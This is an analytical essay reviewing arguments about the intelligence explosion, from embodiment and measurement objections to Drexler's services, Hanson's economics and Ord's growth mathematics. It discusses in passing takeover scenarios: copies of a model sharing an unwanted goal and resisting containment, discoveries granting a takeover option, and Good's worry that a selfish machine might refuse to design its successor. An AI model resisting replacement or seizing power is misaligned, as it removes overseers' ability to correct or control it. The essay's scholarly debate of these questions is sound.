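Chalmers had suggested that people could build the first advanced AI inside a simulated world and study it there before letting it affect the real world. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen replied in 2012 with the paper "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out". Philosophers use the brain in a vat, which a scientist keeps alive and connects to a computer, as an example of a mind with no body.

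Heylighen holds that intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange between a body and its surroundings. A child, for example, learns how cups behave by pushing one and seeing it slide, then pushing harder and seeing it fall. A program confined to a computer has no such exchange, so he thinks it could not become superintelligent by improving itself. He thinks people find the opposite idea natural because they still retain some dualism, the doctrine associated with Descartes that mind and body are separate substances. They no longer believe in a soul, but they still imagine intelligence as something inside the head that could function without the rest of the world.

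Heylighen is denying that the computer is the one thing whose intelligence grows. He doesn't deny that superhuman intelligence is possible. He expects it to emerge from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he calls the Global Brain. (Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of separate services also does without a mind in a box.)

Chalmers replied that engineers could give an AI a body. He could also have said that how much contact with the world a program needs depends on the task it is meant to improve at. AlphaGo Zero needed only games against itself. A program that writes other programs needs a computer to run them on, which it already has. A program that designs chips needs data on how real chips behave, so it has to wait for a factory to make them.

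Heylighen's argument works well against a sealed program that becomes superintelligent by pure thought. But when the program can run experiments, the argument is mostly about how long each new design takes. If every design needs three months of tests in a factory, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than an engineer will still need at least three months per design. The explosion would be slower, perhaps too slow to deserve the name, but the idea would still be coherent.

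### Bennett's computational dualism

In "Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence" (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that people who talk about intelligent software hold another form of dualism, with software in place of mind and hardware in place of body. He reasons that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and that software has no behaviour until hardware interprets it, so nobody can say how intelligent a piece of software is by itself.

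For example, a toy robot might run a program made of 1s and 0s, which its makers intend to mean "turn left" and "turn right". In one robot, these turns lead to the charger. A second robot has its motors wired the other way round, so the same program drives it off the table. Because the program succeeds in one robot and fails in the other, there is no answer to how good the program itself is at finding the charger.

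Leike and Hutter's results about AIXI are a mathematical case of the same problem, because a reference machine is in effect the hardware that interprets a program.

Bennett therefore argues that the smallest thing that can have a level of intelligence is a program together with the machine that runs it and the surroundings it acts on. This is a sound objection to the idea of a superintelligence as pure code that would be equally intelligent wherever it ran. It also shows that defenders of the intelligence explosion have to be careful when counting generations, because a system may do better when engineers move its program to a faster chip, even if the program is unchanged.

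But a claim about an explosion can be about whole systems. In the ninety-day test that compares machines with human teams, every contestant runs on specified computers, so each score measures a program and its hardware together. In practice, the choice of hardware often makes little difference, because manufacturers build processors to common standards so that the same program will do the same thing on millions of them.

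Bennett describes thinking as part of the environment in which it happens, but he doesn't conclude that machine intelligence is meaningless. He defines intelligence as the ability to generalise and adapt, derives upper limits on it, and concludes that general AI will be safer, but more limited, than others have supposed. To derive those limits, he must think intelligence is a quantity, so his disagreement with believers in an explosion is about how far it can rise.

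### How common is the projection?

All four critics write as if projection were widespread. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a literature review, gives some evidence about this. It examines the unstated assumptions in academic writing about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

The reviewers searched two databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024 and found 233 items. They removed 45 duplicates, read the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110. After a closer reading they ruled out 29 more, which left 81 papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a common coding sheet.

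Bareis and colleagues report that many of the papers draw analogies between humans and machines and tend to anthropomorphise the machines. A "considerable proportion" define dangerous AI partly by mental states such as consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and often assume, without explaining how, that machines will reach these states. One author, Harvey, expects AI to develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Another, Saavedra-Rivano, divides the future into periods before and after machines become self-conscious.

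Claims like these deserve the criticism. Nobody has shown that a machine that gets better at solving problems must eventually start to worry about death. But the review doesn't report how many of the 81 papers make such claims, so we can't tell from it how common the claims are.

The reviewers also apply the word "anthropomorphic" to writers who merely compare what machines and people can do, for example in games or on benchmarks. Such comparisons don't require projecting a human mind onto the machine, just as James Watt could compare his steam engines with horses without thinking the engines had a horse's desires. The reviewers cite the same papers by the philosopher Leonard Dung as examples both of defining AI by its capabilities and of defining it by mental states, but the definition they quote from him is a list of capabilities, including planning, persuasion, hacking and science.

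The sample is also a poor guide to the explosion claim. The reviewers searched for terms about existential risk and uncontrollable or rogue AI, and they left out books and blogs, where much of the argument about an explosion has taken place. Their evidence supports Rao's suspicion about a good deal of writing on AI risk, but it doesn't show that the idea of an explosion depends on the assumptions they found.

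### Could a superintelligence do without a self?

Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and the philosophy of mind, discussed selfhood in "Satori Before Singularity" (2012), another response to Chalmers. He asked how much sense we can make of a mind whose design is superior in kind to ours, rather than one that is merely faster. Satori is a Zen Buddhist word for awakening, in which a person sees through the idea of a separate self.

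Shanahan suggested that human thought is limited because our biology makes us divide reality into a subject, who has experiences, and the objects of those experiences. An AI without that biology might overcome this limit. It would then lack a human kind of self, which Shanahan thought might make it superior to us.

Rao thinks that a mind can't get started without dividing the world into "I" and "not-I", while Shanahan thinks that a better mind might stop making this division. They may be talking about different divisions. A robot that picks up cups has to distinguish a movement of its own arm from a movement of the cup, or it will knock things over. It can do this by recording the commands it sends to its motors, without believing that it is a subject separate from a world of objects. So Rao can be right that an effective agent needs a working boundary between itself and the world, even if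 Shanahan is right that it doesn't need a human sense of self.

But we have little reason to think that losing this sense of self would make a machine more capable. Experienced meditators sometimes report that theirs has dissolved, though it isn't obvious that they become better at engineering. Shanahan's suggestion is more useful as a counterexample, because he describes a superintelligence that isn't a more powerful human mind. The idea of superintelligence therefore doesn't require us to imagine a self in the usual sense.

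### Kasparov's mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turn the charge of projection back on the sceptics. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two ways to go wrong about AI. One is anthropomorphism, or expecting an AI to behave like a person, and the other is "mechanomorphism", or expecting it to behave like a stereotypical machine, as rigid and mindless as a lawnmower.

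They think both mistakes come from assuming that only a humanlike mind can work. Anthropomorphists conclude that a machine must be like us because it works, while mechanomorphists see that it isn't like us and conclude that it can't work.

In 1989 an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world chess champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous because he thought no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. In February 1996, in the first game of a match against Deep Blue, the computer gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage that Kasparov thought no computer could see. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the rematch in 1997.

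Yudkowsky and Soares think that Kasparov imagined a human player with the intuition taken out, who would play badly. They compare this mistake to expecting a robot arm to fail because it has no blood. Deep Blue had nothing like intuition and judged each position by a fairly simple method, but it looked at so many positions (about 200 million a second, by Searle's figure) that it found the inspired moves anyway. It also had no love of chess and no wish to win, and a human player who lost these would probably give up the game.

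They apply the same standard to arguments on their own side. They believe advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, but reject the argument that it will do so in revenge for years of unpaid work, because nobody has shown that a machine would have the feelings behind revenge.

The counter-charge doesn't apply to Searle, who never said that machines would perform badly and in 1999 granted that they would do everything Kurzweil predicted. It does apply to Heylighen and to Rao's claims about language models. Both infer that because human or animal minds depend on something, such as a body or a boundary between self and world, a machine without it can't become very capable. To support that inference, they would need to show that nothing else could do the same job.

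But Yudkowsky and Soares would also need evidence that something else can, and one example from chess doesn't provide it for science or engineering. Even in chess, Kasparov wasn't completely wrong. Modern programs such as Stockfish combine search with a neural network that evaluates a position without looking ahead, somewhat as a grandmaster does at a glance. These programs are much stronger than Deep Blue, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the programs would play worse without the network.

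## The case for an explosion without a single mind

Someone can agree that no single mind inside a computer will ever improve itself and still expect machines to improve faster and faster. Factories have become more productive for two centuries without any machine rebuilding itself, because people use machine tools to make parts for better machine tools. Several writers expect AI to improve in a similar way, through changes spread across many programs and, in some accounts, people.

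### Drexler's services

The most detailed version comes from an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, finds the intelligence explosion plausible but thinks people have wrongly tied it to a single agent that transforms itself. He expects "comprehensive AI services" instead. A service is anything a system does for someone, such as translating a letter or steering a car. His argument runs roughly as follows:

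1. AI research consists of many different tasks, such as writing training algorithms, devising tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires competence at everything.
2. If AI will eventually be able to do any human task, it will be able to do each of these, because they are human tasks.
3. Developers will automate the tasks one by one, as they learn how.
4. Each automated task speeds up research, including research into how to automate the rest.
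5. Developing a new service is also a task. Once developers have automated it, people can ask for a service that doesn't exist yet, and the programs that build services can help to build their own replacements.

In 2019 Drexler pointed to programs that had already found better training methods and network designs, although people still had to decide what the programs should search through. He warns against thinking only about full automation, because partial automation can greatly speed up research.

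Suppose that developing a new system takes ten tasks, done one after another, and that each takes a person ten days. If software does nine of them a hundred times faster and a person still does the tenth, the total falls from 100 days to 10.9, about a ninefold speedup. If software also does the tenth a hundred times faster, the total falls to one day, a hundredfold speedup.

Drexler says that nothing in this process corresponds to "self"-improvement. One service might design a faster chip, which another uses to train a better programming service. The new programming service might then produce a better chip-design service, without any service having rewritten itself.

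He thinks people imagine a single mind because human minds are the only high-level intelligence they know. Even the theory of rational agents, which leaves out human emotions and values, began as an idealised picture of a human decision maker. But engineers can separate abilities that always come together in a person, such as doing a task and learning to do it better. A person learns to drive from her own mistakes, while a company can collect data from millions of miles of driving a day, train one program on it and send that program to every car in its fleet. The cars themselves don't need to be able to learn. Similarly, a translation program could be far better than any human translator without being able to improve itself.

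A collection of services might still behave like one agent, but Drexler sees no reason why it must. Developers can build one service to propose designs and another to find fault with them. There is no standard way to combine several agents' aims into one set, as a familiar voting puzzle shows. In this example, three services rank chip designs A, B and C. The first ranks them by speed as A, B, C, the second by cost as B, C, A, and the third by reliability as C, A, B. A majority ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, so no single ranking matches all the majority results.

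The puzzle also raises a problem for Drexler. A laboratory that decided every replacement by such a vote could replace C with B, B with A, and A with C, and end up where it began. A process without a single agent needs a consistent standard of improvement for its gains to add up. But the laboratory's managers could choose a test score as the standard, so it need not come from an agent inside the machines.

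Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a unified agent with open-ended goals, and that one might emerge by accident. He claims only that an explosion doesn't require such an agent and that building one would add little benefit. He argues that anyone able to build a self-improving agent would first have tools good enough to speed up ordinary research, and could use those instead.

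### Engelbart's tools

Robin Hanson had defended an economic form of this view a decade earlier. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI, or a small team of them, could improve fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began with the fact that people use tools to improve other tools. He imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

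The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Useful tools depend on a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AIs to be an exception.

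Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop of self-improvement was too weak to succeed where an AI's might. Better software made the engineers more productive but left their brains unchanged. He said that in human history, and in evolution before it, the designer had nearly always stayed much the same while its products improved. An AI that understood and rewrote its own code would improve the designer too.

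This is a good reason not to rely much on Engelbart's case, but it doesn't favour a single mind. In Drexler's model, too, no part of the research process has to stay fixed once developers have automated all of it. Hanson's point about small insights doesn't rule out a rapid explosion either, because the large community that supplies them could consist of programs.

Two other writers take positions close to Hanson's. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in a 2011 blog post that specialised machines would easily beat a general intelligence in the marketplace, even if someone could build one. The philosopher Magnus Vinding stresses that machines already help people to improve machines. Engineers need software to lay out a modern chip, and the chip then runs the software that lays out the next one. If this counts as recursive self-improvement, the idea is coherent, because it describes something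 that already happens. But the chip industry has run this loop for decades without an intelligence explosion, so we can predict little about how fast a loop will go just from knowing that it exists.

### Earlier leaps in intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue from a much longer history. They think the picture of one titanic mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, because earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new ways of thinking together and not from better individual brains. They give these examples:

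- Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew.
- Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, without working it all out again.
- Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do what none of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand their role in the economy, but the system he worked in did more than he could have done alone.

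They infer that the next explosion will also be social, with intelligence growing "like a city" as billions of people work with even more AI agents. These agents can copy themselves, give the copies parts of a problem and combine the results.

The first example doesn't fit the pattern. The psychologist Robin Dunbar, whose work they cite for it, found that primates living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain. If group life led to bigger brains, this leap did involve better individual brains. The other two do fit, but nobody at the time knew how to improve a brain. AI developers can both improve each program and organise programs into better groups. We can't learn from history which will matter more, because no earlier society had both options.

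Evans and colleagues also say that the explosion is, in a real sense, "already here", in teams of people and AI agents and inside AI models themselves. But Good meant machines that far surpass human intelligence, and a person who gets more done with an AI assistant is not an example.

### Voices inside a model

Evans and colleagues support their view with an experiment that two of them helped run. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. They asked whether the working resembles a conversation and whether this helps.

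They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. They then used a seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four features of conversation in the working: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the working, they found that DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to produce questions and answers than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. For QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

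This shows only a correlation, because reasoning models might be conversational and accurate for separate reasons. So the researchers took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found a pattern of internal activity that normally accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!" They strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Over 1,024 problems, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When the researchers pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

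In a third experiment, they trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common in its reasoning, although nobody had rewarded them. Models that first practised on dialogues also learned faster than models that first practised on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of training, accuracy was about 38% for the dialogue models and 28% for the monologue models. With a different base model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

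These are large effects, but the training experiments used small models and simple tasks. Countdown also favours anything that makes a model stop and try something else. Strengthening the surprise pattern made the model check its results more often, and Kim and colleagues estimate that part of the gain came from checking and similar habits. A person working alone would get the same benefit from noticing a mistake and starting again.

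The number of voices in a model's working is also hard to determine. The researchers tested their judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. Those debates had real speakers to check the judge's answers against, but for a model's working there may be no correct answer.

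The main difficulty for the question of unity is that the voices all come from one model, and in the training experiment they all served the same reward. The model may therefore still be one thing and one agent, like a person who argues with herself. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a reasoning model is a simulated group or one mind that simulates a group. Their results suggest that argument improves reasoning, which is compatible with an explosion driven by a single system that argues with itself.

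### Ten thousand copies

Some people who fear an explosion also define it as involving many AIs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs collectively designs the next generation, and they explicitly contrast this with a single AI that edits itself. In their example, developers build one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and then copy it 10,000 times.

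On paper, that is as much work as a million human researchers could do. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. Assuming only a tenfold speedup leaves ample room for delays, such as waiting for experiments to finish. They say an explosion could follow if the rounds of improvement are fast enough and don't soon level off.

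The ten thousand copies might be a single agent. Human researchers have different teachers, ambitions and employers, whereas copies of one model start with the same abilities and tendencies. If the model acquired an unwanted goal in training, all the copies may have it, and they may work towards it together without needing to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the AIs doing the research as a population, but they refer to the result as "such an AI", which they say might be as hard for us to contain as an adult would be for a group of three-year-olds.

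Copying doesn't guarantee a common goal, however. A company can tell one copy to write a program and another to break it, much as one model can argue both sides of a question in its reasoning. Copies are more likely to share blind spots than goals. Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a certain fault. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, all five will miss it one time in five. A population of copies may therefore lack much of the variety that Hanson and Evans and colleagues think makes a large community useful, even if its members have different jobs.

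A single owner could control all the programs that share the work. All ten thousand copies could run in one company's data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state which started this kind of process could gain a lasting monopoly on power.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this kind of concentration in 2008. Hanson said that the best competitor tends to get far ahead of the rest if one success makes the next easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The gap tends to be narrow if competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. He thought the benefits of farming and industry had spread fairly widely, mainly because information leaked. Yudkowsky expected AI to contain "upward cliffs", meaning discoveries that would give whoever made them first the option of taking over, even if everyone had shared their results until then. Hanson replied that he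 had yet to hear an argument for this. Even if they agreed that ten thousand programs did the research, they would still disagree about how much information would leak and whether there would be such discoveries.

Another reply to Drexler is that unified agents may work better than services. Whenever one service passes a job to another, someone has to specify the task and check the result. A single system that does the whole job can retain the reasons for an early choice and change that choice later. Customers may also prefer to hand over a whole goal, such as running a warehouse, rather than buy and coordinate forty services.

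Developments since 2019 give this reply some support. The leading AI companies now sell general models that can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and they increasingly let these models carry out long tasks on their own. Szabo's prediction looks doubtful in this market, although specialised programs are still better at some tasks, such as chess. Drexler can answer that he is describing what AI systems do, not how engineers build them, so one model could supply many services. That is a fair reading of his book, but it makes his account harder to test, because almost any useful AI system supplies some service.

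### What remains of Good's idea

These writers would have refuted Good's argument if it needed a single mind, but it works just as well if we replace "machine" with "system of services". Good didn't mind whether people counted one machine or several. Either version still needs evidence that the gains continue.

This account weakens both the popular picture of a program that becomes cleverer by reading and rewriting its own code and Good's worry that a selfish machine might refuse to design its successor. A chip-design service can't influence whether a laboratory replaces it, unless someone has built it into an agent that cares about being replaced.

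Drexler's services need not be a single thing or agent, but they still form a loose lineage. The lineage is a web because services of different kinds help produce one another's successors, and this web can improve from year to year. To call that improvement an intelligence explosion, we would compare what all the services together can do each year with what they could do the year before, without picking out any one program as having become more intelligent.

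The versions that include people are harder to count as restatements, because Good described an intelligence explosion driven by machines. Drexler allows people to go on guiding the work, but his argument leads to machines that can do all the research, and Hendrycks and colleagues require this by definition. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, expect people to remain part of the system whose intelligence grows. If progress would slow to its old pace whenever the people stopped working, then machines would be making a civilisation more capable, as printing presses and steam engines did, and Good's argument would not yet apply.

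## Does an explosion depend on how intelligence is measured?

Comparing what machines can do this year with what they could do last year gives us at most a ranking from worse to better. An explosion is a kind of growth, and people usually describe growth with numbers. Thorstad's definition of a singularity hypothesis requires a specified quantity and a claim that its growth accelerates. But people can assign numbers to the same series of machines in many ways, and growth that looks steady on one scale may look runaway on another. Ord works out which claims about an explosion remain true when the scale changes.

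### Faster than exponential, but not singular

Ord starts from the standard formula for the growth of a capability *A*, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ, where *k* is a constant and *r* describes how strongly current capability affects further progress. If *r* is 0, *A* rises by the same amount every year, and if *r* is ½, it eventually grows as the square of time. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, because doubling *A* doubles the rate of progress. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* becomes infinite in a finite time.

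Ord replaces *kA*ʳ with any rule *f*(*A*) and asks how long *A* would take to reach infinity. At each level, *A* is rising at the speed *f*(*A*), so a small rise d*A* takes the time d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times gives the total:

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from the starting level to infinity

If this integral converges, meaning that it has a finite value, *A* passes every level before the date *t*\*. (The rule must also stay above zero all the way up, or growth would stop.)

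The table compares three rules. Each starts at *A* = 2, with *k* chosen so that the first doubling takes one year.

| Rise in *A* | *kA* | *kA* log *A* | *kA*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 to 8 | 1 year | 0.58 years | 0.5 years |
| 8 to 16 | 1 year | 0.42 years | 0.25 years |
| 16 to 32 | 1 year | 0.32 years | 0.125 years |
| **2 to infinity** | **never** | **never** | **2 years** |

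With *kA* log *A*, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times don't shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so *A* remains finite at any given time. After ten years *A* would be a number with 309 digits, whereas under the exponential rule it would be 2,048.

The usual formula leaves out growth of this kind, because it jumps from exponential to singular growth as soon as *r* exceeds 1. Ord thinks *A* log *A* could describe a real process. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to log *A* because they pick up a few ideas from one another. Their combined contribution would then be proportional to *A* log *A*. He admits this is a narrow case, which duplicated work or harder problems could easily upset.

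### Each turn of the loop takes time

These equations assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately, but real feedback has a delay. If a microphone stands thirty metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps. The steps in AI research can be months long, because someone has to train and test a new system before it can help with the next one.

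Suppose that each turn of the loop takes a year and adds *A*² to *A*. If *A* starts at 1, its yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The corresponding equation without a delay, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², would reach infinity at the end of the first year, when the delayed version has only reached 2. The delayed version would never reach infinity, even with a faster-growing rule, because a finite number of finite additions has a finite sum.

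In this example, the average doubling time still falls, from twelve months in the first year to about one month in the fifth. Doubling times can fall towards zero without a singularity, so ever shorter doubling times for AI capabilities don't by themselves show that one is approaching. Ord recommends watching the generation time instead, which stays at a year here.

He proves that growth in steps is singular exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and *A* has no upper limit. The gains don't have to get bigger, and adding 1 each time is enough if infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. No gain is large enough to make up for generation times whose sum is infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found much the same threshold for computers that design their own successors. If the *n*th generation works *n* times as fast as the first, the generation times in years are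 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If it works *n*² times as fast, the times are 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64 years.

The speed explosion, in which successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, meets both conditions and reaches infinity at year 4. If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a chip, the first five doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ and ¼ years. At year 4, computers are then only 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, their speed doubles four times a year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

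This minimum removes the singularity, but growth is still very fast. By year 6, computers would be 8,192 times as fast as at the start, compared with 8 times as fast if their speed had doubled every two years.

The series of halving intervals simplifies an argument in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). His equations describe a research community of people and machines. The community grows at a rate equal to its spending on computers multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and faster as the community grows.

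Solomonoff calculated that the community would become infinite in 4.62 years if it spent enough to match the original human community in one year at the starting prices. With a tenth of that spending, it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. He thought an infinite result usually means that the equations have broken down, and instead expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in about eleven years.

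Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise gives the software loop the shortest delays and chip production the longest, since chip production requires new factories. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that organises its work and gives it tools. But Ord expects those improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

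He therefore describes an explosion that happens in phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth speeds up as automation shortens the generation time, then settles into a faster exponential when that time can't fall further. Finally, capability levels off, possibly far below the highest intelligence that physics allows, for example because the training data contain too little about some subjects.

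### The same machines on two scales

People usually report the strength of chess programs as Elo ratings. On this scale, a player with a 400-point lead has odds of about ten to one of beating its opponent. A program that gains 100 points a year is improving linearly in Elo. But its odds against an opponent that never improves rise tenfold every four years, so by that measure it is improving exponentially. Ord notes that some papers describe progress in chess as merely linear, apparently without noticing that the description depends on the scale.

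Elo is a logarithm of the odds, apart from some constants, and taking a logarithm turns any exponential curve into a straight line. It can also slow growth that is faster than exponential. If a score grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30% and so on, it outgrows every exponential, but its logarithm rises no faster than the square of time. So there may be no fact about whether machine intelligence is growing exponentially or faster until someone chooses a scale. The "accelerated growth" in Thorstad's definition has the same weakness, since growth that accelerates on one scale may not accelerate on another.

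Singular growth remains singular after this change. A new scale changes the number we give each machine but not when the machine arrives. In the speed explosion, computing speed passes every level before year 4. If we count the doublings instead, which amounts to taking a logarithm, the score is 1 at year 2, 2 at year 3, 3 at year 3½, and so on, so it also passes every level before year 4.

Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. Switching between similar measures never changes whether growth is singular, but it can change whether growth is faster than exponential. So someone looking for singular growth doesn't have to choose between a score and its logarithm.

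They do have to choose between measures that aren't similar. Suppose a system gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month, reaching zero after ten months. Its accuracy rises steadily from 90% to 100%. But engineers often measure reliability by how long a system runs between failures. By that measure, this system averages 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months, 1,000 three days before the end, and infinitely many at the end.

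A score calculated as 1 divided by the error rate becomes infinite when a system makes no errors on the test. This is possible, and the system may be no better than before at anything outside the test. Hutter's rescaling of chess programs used the same calculation and also turned steady progress towards perfection into a singularity.

Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. A *coordinate singularity* comes from the way we measure something, while an *essential singularity* remains however we measure it. The physicist Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that his choice of coordinates had produced it. The singularity at the centre is essential. The infinite run of correct answers is a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when we measure accuracy instead.

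A popular measure of AI progress could behave in the same way. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord compares this to the average time between failures. If the time horizon became infinite, the system could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, however long they were, but it might still be bad at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

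An essential singularity in intelligence is harder to define. Any singularity in *A* disappears on the scale *A*/(1 + *A*), where 9 becomes 0.9, 99 becomes 0.99, and infinity becomes 1. In physicists' equations, the curvature of space-time becomes infinite at the centre of a black hole whatever coordinates they choose, but nobody has found an equivalent for intelligence.

The number of cycles the improvement loop has completed is perhaps the closest thing we have to a measure that doesn't depend on how intelligence is scored. If infinitely many cycles fitted into four years, that would be true however anyone scored the machines. But it would show only that the loop had sped up without limit, not that the machines had become much better. People could also disagree about what counts as a cycle, and Ord allows that some loops have no clear generations.

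### Why recent models count labour

A model can avoid most of the difficulty by measuring how much research machines do instead of how intelligent they are. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and several later papers take roughly this approach. Suppose AI systems can already do research as well as people, and they run in a data centre of fixed size. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many systems, the data centre does twice as much research, even though no system has become more intelligent.

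Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use a model of this kind, holding the computing hardware fixed and letting research labour rise in proportion to the quality of the software. Ord shows how such models can produce singular growth by adapting an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, while *β* allows for ideas becoming harder to find. In an ordinary economy, *L* is the number of human researchers, which changes slowly. If AI systems do the research, *L* is *C* × *A*, where *C* is the amount of computing hardware. Substituting this into the equation and keeping *C* fixed gives a rate proportional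 to *A*ʳ, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

So growth in this model is singular if *λ* is greater than *β*, which means the benefit of extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and growth is singular. If *β* is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.9 and growth is slower than exponential.

Labour has a natural unit, the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. Unlike "twice as intelligent", "twice as much research" therefore has a fairly clear meaning, and so does the claim that the amount of research is growing faster than exponentially. If *A* were an intelligence score, the model would also need a rule for how much research a machine with a given score can do.

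Ord calls the growth in such models a "labour explosion". He thinks they may still set a lower bound for an intelligence explosion, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do some of both.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several areas of research that help one another. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The paper uses "explosive" to mean faster than exponential. That label has a definite meaning for labour, but Ord's result about generation times still applies. If every turn of the loop took at least a week, the singularity would disappear, though growth in the first few years might look much the same.

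A large amount of labour also differs from great ability. Solomonoff thought the labour might produce even more than his equations implied. In a note added to his 1985 essay, he argued that making a machine *n* times as large raises its scientific output by much more than a factor of *n*, because all its parts can share what they know in detail, while human scientists have to explain things to one another in words.

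In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) expects extra labour to become less useful in the long run. The standard equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. If *λ* is 0.7, that factor is about 1.6, whether the number rises from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need to find improvements, install them, test them and then improve on the results.

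He adds a term for "parallelization technology", meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as an accurate simulator of the factory. If this technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual prediction of an explosion stands. If it improves more slowly than labour grows but faster than the software improves, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise forever.

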